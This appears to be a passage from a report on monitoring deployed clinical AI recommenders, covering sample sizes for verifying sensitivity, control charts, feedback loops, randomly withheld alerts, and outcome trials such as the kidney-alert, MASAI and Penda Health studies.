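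Testing on artificially altered images can also make label-free estimates look more accurate than they are. Li and colleagues trained a model to outline stroke damage on brain scans from a single scanner. They measured its performance by the F1 score, which reflects how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's. When they altered the original scanner's images in 83 artificial ways, MOVAL's estimate of the score was off by 2.1 points on average. On 565 real scans from 12 other scanners, it was off by 25.5 points. Yet for models that outlined the prostate and the heart, the errors on real scans from elsewhere were only 1.6 and 2.6 points. A hospital without verified outlines could not be sure whether the error in its own estimate was small or large.

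MOVAL works only if the relation between a model's confidence and its correctness carries over to the new data. Li and colleagues designed it for changes of scanner or imaging protocol. They warn that the labelling rules and the kinds of patients should stay the same, and that it works best when the disease is about as common as before. They acknowledge that no method can estimate performance from unlabelled data without such assumptions. They advise checking a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe, and reviewing cases by hand when different measures of confidence disagree. A steady estimate is therefore weak evidence that the model still performs well, though a falling one can be a useful early warning.

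### Checking a sample against verified diagnoses

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It needs patients whom a trustworthy reference standard has confirmed as sick, and a common formula for their number is

n = [z₁ × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.8. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, z₁ is 1.645. If it wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. The result is (0.494 + 0.337)² ÷ 0.01, or about 70 sick patients.

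The hospital would raise an alarm if the recommender missed at least 12 of the 70. If the patients' results are independent, the chance of an alarm is 4% when sensitivity is still 90% and 77% when it has fallen to 80%. The second figure is slightly below the target because the formula is an approximation.

The hospital cannot find these 70 sick patients by checking only those the recommender flags, because it most needs to know about the ones the recommender missed. If it checks patients at random, it needs about 700 when 10% are sick and 3,500 when 2% are. At 50 patients a week, that takes 14 and 70 weeks respectively. Detecting a smaller drop in performance, or one that affects only some patients, requires checking far more patients.

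| Change to detect | Verified sick patients | Patients to verify, 10% sick | Patients to verify, 2% sick |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 70 | 700 | 3,500 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 250 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients | 70 | 7,000 | 35,000 |

These numbers also hold only if the original sensitivity was exactly 90%. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) points out that hospitals often have to estimate a model's original performance, although many monitoring methods were designed as if it were known. If the 90% was estimated from an earlier sample of the same size as the new one, each sample would need about 160 sick patients.

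Hospitals can save effort by using substitute labels, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of an outcome at 90 days. Dolin and colleagues warn that these labels add noise and can become less reliable over time. Hospitals can also verify the cases where the model is least certain. This may find errors sooner, but it can miss errors in the model's high-confidence predictions, and analysts have to weight the results to make them representative of all patients.

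Dolin and colleagues suggest a further test to find changes that an average hides. It records whether each prediction was correct and checks whether the errors now fall on different kinds of patients. This test also depends on verified diagnoses.

### Raising an alarm

Hospitals have to repeat these tests, and each repetition can raise a false alarm. If nothing changes and each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The AI Clinician used 48 variables. Testing each of them every week at the same 5% rate would produce about 125 false alarms a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

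A simple remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 12 monthly tests, each would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. But to keep 80% power, the hospital would need 127 verified sick patients every month instead of 70. Dolin and colleagues recommend newer procedures that limit the proportion of alarms that are false, which is less strict than avoiding false alarms altogether.

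Control charts, which engineers developed to monitor factories, track a single number over time. Suppose a recommender assesses 1,200 patients a week and normally flags 14% of them. The weekly share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when the share is more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means below 11% or above 17%. If new equipment raises the usual share to 15.5%, most weekly shares will still be within the limits, and the alarm will take about 15 weeks on average.

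A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations:

Sₜ = the larger of 0 and Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is this week's share, μ is the normal share and k is an allowance for chance variation. The total, S, starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. With μ = 14, k = 0.5 and h = 4, a steady share of 15.5% adds 1 to the total each week and triggers the alarm in the fifth week. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but raise more false alarms. Neither chart can show whether an outbreak, the new equipment or a fault in the model caused the change.

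### Who may switch the system off

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports on a talk by Marcus Schabacker, president of ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety. Schabacker urged hospitals to settle, before they introduce an AI device, who has the authority to intervene. According to the article, someone must be responsible for overriding the device at once, someone for suspending it across a unit, and someone for deciding that it is safe to use again. Hospitals can test the plan with drills.

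The right response depends on the alarm. If a laboratory has changed its units, every output may be wrong, and whoever is on duty should be able to stop the system immediately. If a label-free estimate has dropped by a few points, it makes more sense to verify additional diagnoses before deciding whether to stop it. Stopping the system also carries risks. Nurses who rely on its sepsis alerts may be checking some patients less often, so the hospital needs a plan for working without the alerts.

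A hospital still needs a monitoring plan even if a clinician must approve each output. Schabacker gave the example of a doctor who glances at an X-ray that software has already interpreted. Unless the hospital audits these reviews, it does not know how many serious errors the doctor catches.

Developers could instead let the model keep learning from new patients, so that it adapts without anyone raising an alarm. Dolin and colleagues object that this needs a steady supply of correct labels, and that a model that keeps changing is hard to audit. It may also adapt to random fluctuations and get worse without anyone noticing.

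### When successful treatment makes a warning look false

Even verified outcomes can be misleading if the recommender has influenced them. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) estimates how likely a patient receiving only standard care is to develop septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. But if a warning leads doctors to give extra treatment that works, the patient never develops shock.

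Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients would go into septic shock under standard care. A recommender flags 900 of them and 450 other patients, so its sensitivity is 90% and its positive predictive value is 67%. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 900 cases.

| | Without extra treatment | With extra treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 900 | 450 |
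| Unflagged patients who go into shock | 100 | 100 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 82% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 67% | 33% |

The recommender has not changed and has helped spare 450 people from shock, but its scores have fallen. A hospital might switch it off because of the lower scores. If developers retrained it on these records, the new version could learn that patients like the 450 are at low risk and stop flagging them.

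Harm can raise a model's accuracy score. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival. Doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with a chance of at least 10%. The patient does not get it and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. If better care had since raised survival on the machine to 30%, the hospital would not find out, because it no longer offers the machine to such patients.

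*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* likewise concludes, in general terms, that a model can harm patients while its performance holds steady, and that a decline in how well it ranks them can be a sign that it is helping. Some models score about as well in live use as on past data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that across three use cases at two German hospitals, the average AUROC was 94.8% on past data and 94.2% in live use. These figures are for predictions made at discharge, when little hospital care remained for a prediction to change.

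*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that analysts must choose a causal quantity to monitor, such as a patient's risk under standard care, and that this choice determines which data they can use. Following only patients who received standard care may work if the records contain all of the doctors' reasons for treating the others. But if doctors treat everyone the recommender flags, no flagged patients remain under standard care for analysts to check.

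### When recommendations decide who gets tested

A recommender can also affect its own monitoring by changing which patients have a diagnosis. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) calls this label selection. In its simulation of 10,000 patients, a model that output each patient's true risk had an AUROC of 0.84. The observed AUROC fell to 0.68 when labels were missing mainly for patients who were easy to classify, and rose to 0.91 when they were missing mainly for difficult patients.

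Corbin and colleagues used Stanford records to build three models that predict whether a blood test for sodium, troponin or haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) will be abnormal. Each model was meant to advise doctors against ordering a test if its result was almost certain. The researchers trained the models on tests from 2015 to 2018 and simulated their use on 10,000 tests of each kind from 2020. When doctors follow the advice, they skip the tests that the model predicts best, so only the difficult ones produce labels for measuring its performance. The observed AUROC (a measure of how well a model separates abnormal results from normal ones) was up to 20% lower than the true one, which could lead a hospital to abandon a model that works.

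Their remedy is to withhold a small share of the alerts at random. Suppose doctors want to order 10,000 tests, and the model can predict 6,000 of them with 98% accuracy and the other 4,000 with 70% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 86.8%. If doctors cancel all of the 6,000 predictable tests, its accuracy appears to be 70%. If the software withholds 5% of its alerts, 300 of the predictable tests go ahead, and the model gets 294 of them right. Each of the 300 counts 20 times, because it represents 20 tests that would have led to an alert:

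(20 × 294 + 2,800) ÷ (20 × 300 + 4,000) = 86.8%

In the simulations, this weighting recovered the true AUROC at every alert threshold and withholding rate tested. It does not require guessing why doctors follow some alerts and ignore others, because alerts are withheld at random. For the same reason, the method leaves out tests that doctors order despite an alert.

The drawback is a less precise estimate. At a withholding rate of 5%, one extra error among the 300 tests counts as 20 errors, and at 1% it would count as 100. The study also simulated the use of the models, so it does not show how doctors would react to a system that is designed to withhold some recommendations.

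### The ethics of withholding alerts

Withholding one of Corbin's alerts may lead to an unnecessary blood test, but withholding a warning of septic shock could lead to a death. Withholding 5% of warnings would give the hospital a sound estimate of the recommender's sensitivity. In the example of 1,350 flagged patients, it would also leave about 68 without a warning. About 45 of them would go into shock without extra treatment, and warnings would have prevented roughly half of those cases (22 or 23).

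Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss a related practice, in which a group of patients receives no risk scores so that developers can safely retrain the model on their data. They examine it in terms of benefit and harm to patients, autonomy and justice, and also consider informed consent, honesty and equipoise (genuine uncertainty about which kind of care is better).

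The case for randomly withholding alerts is strongest under equipoise, when nobody knows whether the alerts help. In the Danish cardiac arrest trial, alerts did not significantly improve the operators' performance, so a patient might lose nothing if a similar system withheld an alert. Withholding alerts for monitoring is much harder to justify once good evidence shows that they save lives. Random selection at least spreads the burden fairly, whereas always withholding alerts from the same ward would place all of it on that ward's patients.

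Staff should know that the software withholds some alerts, even though they cannot know which ones. A nurse who is unaware of the practice may take the absence of an alert to mean that a patient is at low risk. Asking each patient for consent may be impractical in an emergency.

Haidar-Wehbe et al. (2022), in *Optimal sizing of a holdout set for safe predictive model updating*, consider how many patients should go without scores. A larger group makes the updated model more accurate but denies more people the benefit of the current one. They prove that an optimal size exists under their assumptions, but to calculate it, someone must decide how much harm to present patients is acceptable for the sake of later ones.

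If the only problem is that untested patients have no diagnosis, a hospital can often test a random sample of them instead of withholding alerts. This does not help when treatment has changed the outcome, because testing patients later cannot show what would have happened without the treatment.

### How much monitoring takes place

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review covered 692 devices and counted those whose approval documents included a prospective study for this purpose. The 9% therefore measures what companies reported to the FDA. The share of devices actually monitored could be higher, because some manufacturers and hospitals may monitor devices without saying so in these documents, or lower, because others may never carry out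 their plans.

There is even less evidence from hospitals. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the software after launch.

The FDA also collects reports of harm and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE's reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, inaccurate or vague. The reports contained nothing about some of the most important risks, such as training data that did not represent the patients. A reporting system also depends on someone noticing a problem. If both the software and the doctor miss a tumour, the error may go unnoticed and unreported.

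On November 18, 2026, Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part in the project, which aims to measure how devices perform over time in clinical use. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals, according to Health Data Management. ECRI's existing network for reporting medical device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and has received the first ones.

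## Outcome tracking

Monitoring can confirm that a recommender still gives correct recommendations, but patients benefit only if those recommendations improve their care. Outcome tracking compares what happens to patients, such as death, complications or hospital stays, when clinicians use the system and when they do not. This comparison is difficult because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the system.

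### From a correct recommendation to a better outcome

A correct recommendation helps only if a clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it in time, and the action works. It must also concern a patient whom the clinician would otherwise have missed. Suppose the recommender with 95% sensitivity and specificity assesses 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have a serious disease. Clinicians would catch 700 of the sick patients on their own, and the recommender is as likely to flag the other 300 as these 700.

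| Step | Patients left |
|---|---:|
| Sick patients whom clinicians would miss | 300 |
| The recommender flags 95% of them | 285 |
| Clinicians see 90% of these flags | 257 |
| They believe 60% of the flags they see | 154 |
| They act in time for 70% of these patients | 108 |
| Treatment prevents death in 10% of them | 11 |

The recommender saves about 11 lives. Raising its sensitivity to 99% would save less than half a life more on average, while persuading clinicians to believe 90% of the flags would save about five more.

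The recommender can also do harm by flagging healthy patients. It flags 450 of them, and if clinicians see and believe these flags at the same rates, they will treat 243 people who do not need treatment. If the treatment kills 5% of them, about 12 people will die, more than the recommender saves. The absence of an alert can also do harm. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) hypothesizes that clinicians tend to take it as evidence that a patient is safe, but does not measure how often this happens. In the example, the recommender fails to flag 35 of the 700 patients whom clinicians would have caught by themselves, and clinicians who rely on the absence of an alert may now miss them.

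Real systems have failed at each step. In the Danish trial of software that listens for cardiac arrests, downtime limited the software to 75% of the emergency calls (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). Operators could not see alerts on the rest.

*Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors can tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care doctors reviewed doses of fluid and vasopressor that software recommended for patients with sepsis. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were sudden, large errors that most specialists would recognise, so doctors might stop a smaller share of subtle errors.

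Advice can also arrive too late. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model called AI Consult to check clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. An early design gave its advice when the patient moved to the laboratory or pharmacy, by which time the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. Timing is also a problem for sepsis alerts. TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a study in which Epic's model was more accurate than simpler scores at high thresholds, but less timely.

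Even a timely response helps only if there is something useful to do. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, points out that higher sensitivity does not improve care if it does not change how the patient is managed.

### What each study design can attribute to the system

The simplest way to track outcomes is to compare patients before and after a hospital switches on a system. This design is weak because other things change too. Suppose general improvements in care lower sepsis mortality by 1 percentage point every quarter at three hospitals, and an alert lowers it by 1 more point wherever it is on. The hospitals switch on the alert at different times, and the figures in bold are from quarters when it is on.

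| Hospital | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20% | **18%** | **17%** | **16%** |
| B | 22% | 21% | **19%** | **18%** |
| C | 18% | 17% | 16% | **14%** |

At every hospital, average mortality is 3 points lower after the alert than before it, so a before-and-after comparison gives three times the true effect. The staggered roll-out allows a better comparison. Between the first and second quarters, mortality fell by 2 points at hospital A but by only 1 point at B and C, which did not have the alert yet. The difference of 1 point is the alert's effect.

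A stepped-wedge trial introduces an alert system at different hospitals at different times, in random order. This design can separate the system's effect from a trend that all the hospitals share, but not from another change that happens at one hospital just as the system starts. If hospital A hired more nurses in the second quarter, when it started using the system, the system's estimated effect would include the effect of the extra nurses.

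An ordinary randomised trial randomly assigns patients or clinicians to two groups, one with the system and one without, and care in both groups takes place during the same period. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, even in things that nobody recorded. Analysts must compare the groups as they were randomised. Comparing patients whose doctors followed an alert with patients whose doctors ignored it could be misleading, because doctors may ignore alerts about patients who are obviously well or beyond help.

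A randomised trial measures the effect of everything that one group received and the other did not, which may include training and reminders as well as the software. It can also underestimate the effect if clinicians apply what they learn from the alerts to patients in the comparison group. Assigning each clinician or hospital to a single group reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

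Alerts also complicate before-and-after studies because they can change who is diagnosed. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 1,000 patients a year and 100 of them die. An alert then leads doctors to diagnose another 250 mild cases, of whom 5 die, as they would have without the diagnosis. Mortality among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 10% to 8.4%, although the alert has not saved anyone. A hospital that reports fewer deaths per sepsis case after installing an alert therefore needs to show that it counted the same kinds of patients in both periods.

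AONL's *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes, study finds* summarises a review of 22 studies with 19,580 patients, in which sepsis alerts in emergency departments were associated with 19% fewer deaths. This is encouraging, but the difference could partly reflect general improvements in care and changes in diagnosis.

Study design may strongly affect the results of research on alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. Study design may not explain the whole difference, because the alerts also varied and some came with a package of recommended care.

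*Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a before-and-after study in a South American teaching hospital, found lower mortality after the alert was introduced. It suggests that this may be partly because more of the later patients stayed at the mildest stage of kidney injury. The alert may have kept them there, or they may have been less ill from the start, and this design cannot easily distinguish the two.

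### The kidney alert and deaths in two hospitals

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. A simple rule triggered the alert when a patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, had risen enough to meet the standard definition of acute kidney injury. Measured against that definition, the alert was almost perfectly accurate. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors.

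For about half of the patients, the alert appeared with a link to a set of suggested tests whenever a doctor or other clinician who could order treatment opened the record. For the other half, the software recorded the alert without showing it. Clinicians had noticed the alerts, since they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the other. But patients in the alert group fared no better overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the other group.

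The results differed between hospitals.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

Overall mortality was the same in both groups, but in the two non-teaching hospitals it was almost twice as high with alerts. Several facts suggest that this was not just chance. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance in one planned comparison (P = 0.003). Adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not eliminate the increase. Mortality in the usual-care group was not unusually low either, since it matched the 8.6% seen among such patients at these hospitals in the two years before the trial.

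There are also reasons to doubt the finding. Wilson and colleagues had planned to examine each hospital separately, but they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be grouped in many ways, which makes it more likely that one grouping will show a striking difference by chance. They also found no mechanism. The extra fluids, the drugs given and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. The researchers suggest that alerts may distract clinicians from more important work or push them to do something unnecessary, and that larger hospitals may have safeguards against such mistakes. They describe the finding as "hypothesis generating", which seems right. It removes the justification for assuming that an accurate alert is harmless, though it does not prove that the alert killed anyone.

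The ethics boards had waived patients' consent partly because they considered the alert unlikely to affect patients' welfare. An independent safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial but did not analyze each hospital separately, so harm at two small hospitals could easily go unnoticed in the average.

Later evidence is mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, which pooled several studies, concludes that alerts are unlikely to reduce mortality by as much as 10%. Alerts may slow the progression of kidney injury, but patients also received more dialysis. Wilson's team has since tested a more specific alert for patients taking drugs that can worsen the injury, described in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023). Zoler reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*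 that clinicians stopped more of these drugs, and that outcomes improved in one subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients. Unlike the first alert, this one gave clinicians a clear action by naming a drug to stop. Because the benefit appeared in one subgroup, it needs the same caution as the earlier finding of harm in two hospitals.

### Why better recognition did not help emergency operators

In the Danish emergency-call trial, the software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests and operators recognised 77.5%. The trial randomised flagged calls into two groups, and operators saw the alert in only one. Among calls with a confirmed arrest, operators recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better with the alert.

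Sujan and colleagues suggest two explanations, too many false alarms and too little room to improve, and both fit these figures. More than four in five alerts were false. Operators missed 22.5% of all arrests, but in the group without alerts they missed only 9.5% of those the software flagged. Many of the arrests that operators missed may also have been hard for the software to detect, which would make its extra sensitivity less useful than it looks.

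Blomberg and colleagues calculated how many calls their trial needed by assuming a 10-point improvement in the share of arrests recognised. But 90.5% were recognised in the comparison group, so even perfect use of the alerts would have added only 9.5 points. The result therefore rules out a large gain but not a small one, and a small gain could matter for a condition in which a few minutes' delay can be fatal.

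Following every alert across both groups would have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more false alarms and increased urgent ambulance journeys by 2.7%. The trial excluded false alarms from its main comparison, so it cannot show whether the extra journeys would have delayed help for other patients.

### Swedish mammography

AI support fared better in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening called MASAI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas in the image and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to almost 106,000 women over the following two years. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose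 after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The news site ecancer gives the counts.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result met that standard, which shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse by this measure, but does not show that it prevented interval cancers.

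Sensitivity improved more clearly than the outcome did. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Women were randomly assigned to two groups of nearly equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer at the start. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, because the calculation includes only diagnosed cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on having fewer interval cancers.

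The extra detections may still help the women concerned. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which doctors can often treat more easily. Aggressive types of interval cancer were also fewer, 43 compared with 59, though Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description. Showing that fewer women die of breast cancer would take many more years. The trial has already shown a benefit to the health service, a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading.

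The result may have been better partly because fewer steps could fail. The software's score determined how many radiologists read each image, and its marks appeared while they were looking for cancer. The Danish operators had to notice an alert, judge it and change their response in the middle of a call.

### Language-model advice in Kenya

Most of the clinicians at Penda Health are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As they write their notes, AI Consult sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which checks the patient's history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. A red alert is a pop-up that clinicians must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice.

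Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of its clinics in early 2025. For the other half, the software recorded its alerts but did not show them. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits. At first, the tool made little difference to what clinicians did, and the final check still produced a red alert in 35–40% of visits in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

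Independent physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated a sample of 5,666 visits. After the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the physicians judged visits from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees took part.

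Patients' own reports were less encouraging. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the same network, which randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days and lost contact with only 90. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided, without knowing each patient's trial group, which patients had experienced treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

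Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. But the groups had different numbers of patients at each clinic, and in the main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed no clear effect in either direction. As in the earlier study, physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

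The tool might have had a larger effect in the trial if clinicians had followed more of its advice. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Unlike in the first study, clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool, so the trial is a better guide to ordinary use.

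The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have used AI Consult before, and Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes that would trigger a red alert. But the simplest explanation for the result is that most patients in primary care recover anyway. Treatment failed for only 2% of them, and the trial was large enough to detect a halving of that rate but not a modest improvement.

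### How many devices have outcome data

Such trials are uncommon. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Lunde searched the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and the publication database PubMed for studies of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Lunde linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and found posted results for only 12, and only three had been evaluated on patient outcomes.

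The count can miss studies. A trial may appear only in another country's registry, as the Kenyan one does in the Pan-African registry. A registry entry may name the technology but not the product. A hospital may track its patients' outcomes without registering or publishing anything. Some devices were also too new for anyone to have finished a trial.

The count also leaves out software that does not need FDA authorisation, and some of the devices it includes may pose too little risk to need a trial that counts deaths. But it would take very many missed studies to change the general picture, and registering a trial does not guarantee good evidence. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small groups of similar patients.

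### Slow, misrecorded and rare outcomes

Good outcome data take years to collect. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. By then, a developer may have replaced the software. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, because newer models are likely to perform differently.

Outcome records can also be wrong. Wilson and colleagues assumed that patients who left hospital early without a recorded problem were still free of one at 14 days, so a patient who died at home would count as a survivor. That error should affect both groups about equally, but it makes real differences harder to see. Other errors are one-sided. Karraz and Shahin warn that when a clinician misses a disease after the software gave no alert, the incident report may mention only the clinician, not the AI.

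Rare harms are the hardest to find. Suppose a system harms a patient with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

upper 95% limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If nobody comes to harm in 3,000 uses, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 1,000. A system with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 uses without harming anyone. The true rate could be higher still if some harms went unnoticed.

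Before its first study, Penda reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of AI Consult. One had too little information to judge, and none of the other 99 pieces of advice was harmful. The true rate of harmful advice could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 12,000 harmful pieces of advice a year in a network with 400,000 visits. In the later trial, the panel judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice with red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the trial used a newer version and these cases were all ones the software had flagged as serious, but the later result still shows that finding no harm in 99 cases gives little reassurance.

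The problem is worse when patients also come to harm without the software, because researchers then have to detect a difference between two rates. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the software, and the researchers call it safe in the abstract. They are more careful in the discussion, where they say that the lack of a difference does not establish equal safety. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as the trial enrolled.

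Hospitals can collect more cases by continuing to track outcomes after a trial ends, but this is slow too. A hospital that uses a system 30 times a day reaches 3,000 uses in 100 days. To bring the upper limit on the rate of harm down to 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 uses without any harm, which would take almost three years. Pooling results from many hospitals would be faster, but only if the hospitals use the same version in similar ways and look for the same harms.

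## Weighing benefit against risk

Outcome data can show how many patients a recommender helps and how many it harms, but someone still has to judge whether the benefit justifies the harm. That judgment depends on how bad each kind of error is, which sensitivity doesn't measure because it counts every missed patient equally.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. The disease is mild in 900 of them and severe in 100. Untreated, the mild form kills 1 in 500 people and the severe form kills 1 in 2. Two recommenders each miss 50 patients, so both have a sensitivity of 95%. One misses only mild cases, which would lead to 0.1 deaths on average, while the other misses only severe cases, which would lead to 25.

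### Net benefit

Net benefit is a score that credits correct flags and subtracts false ones, weighted by how bad a false flag is relative to a miss:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of sick patients flagged, FP is the number of healthy patients flagged, and n is the total number of patients. The threshold t is the risk of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If t is 10%, the harm of a false flag counts one-ninth as much as the benefit of a correct flag, because doctors accept nine unnecessary treatments for each sick patient they treat. If t is 50%, the harm and benefit count equally.

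The recommender in the example of 10,000 patients flags 950 sick patients and 450 healthy ones:

- at t = 10%, net benefit = 0.095 − 0.045 × 1/9 = 0.090
- at t = 50%, net benefit = 0.095 − 0.045 × 1 = 0.050

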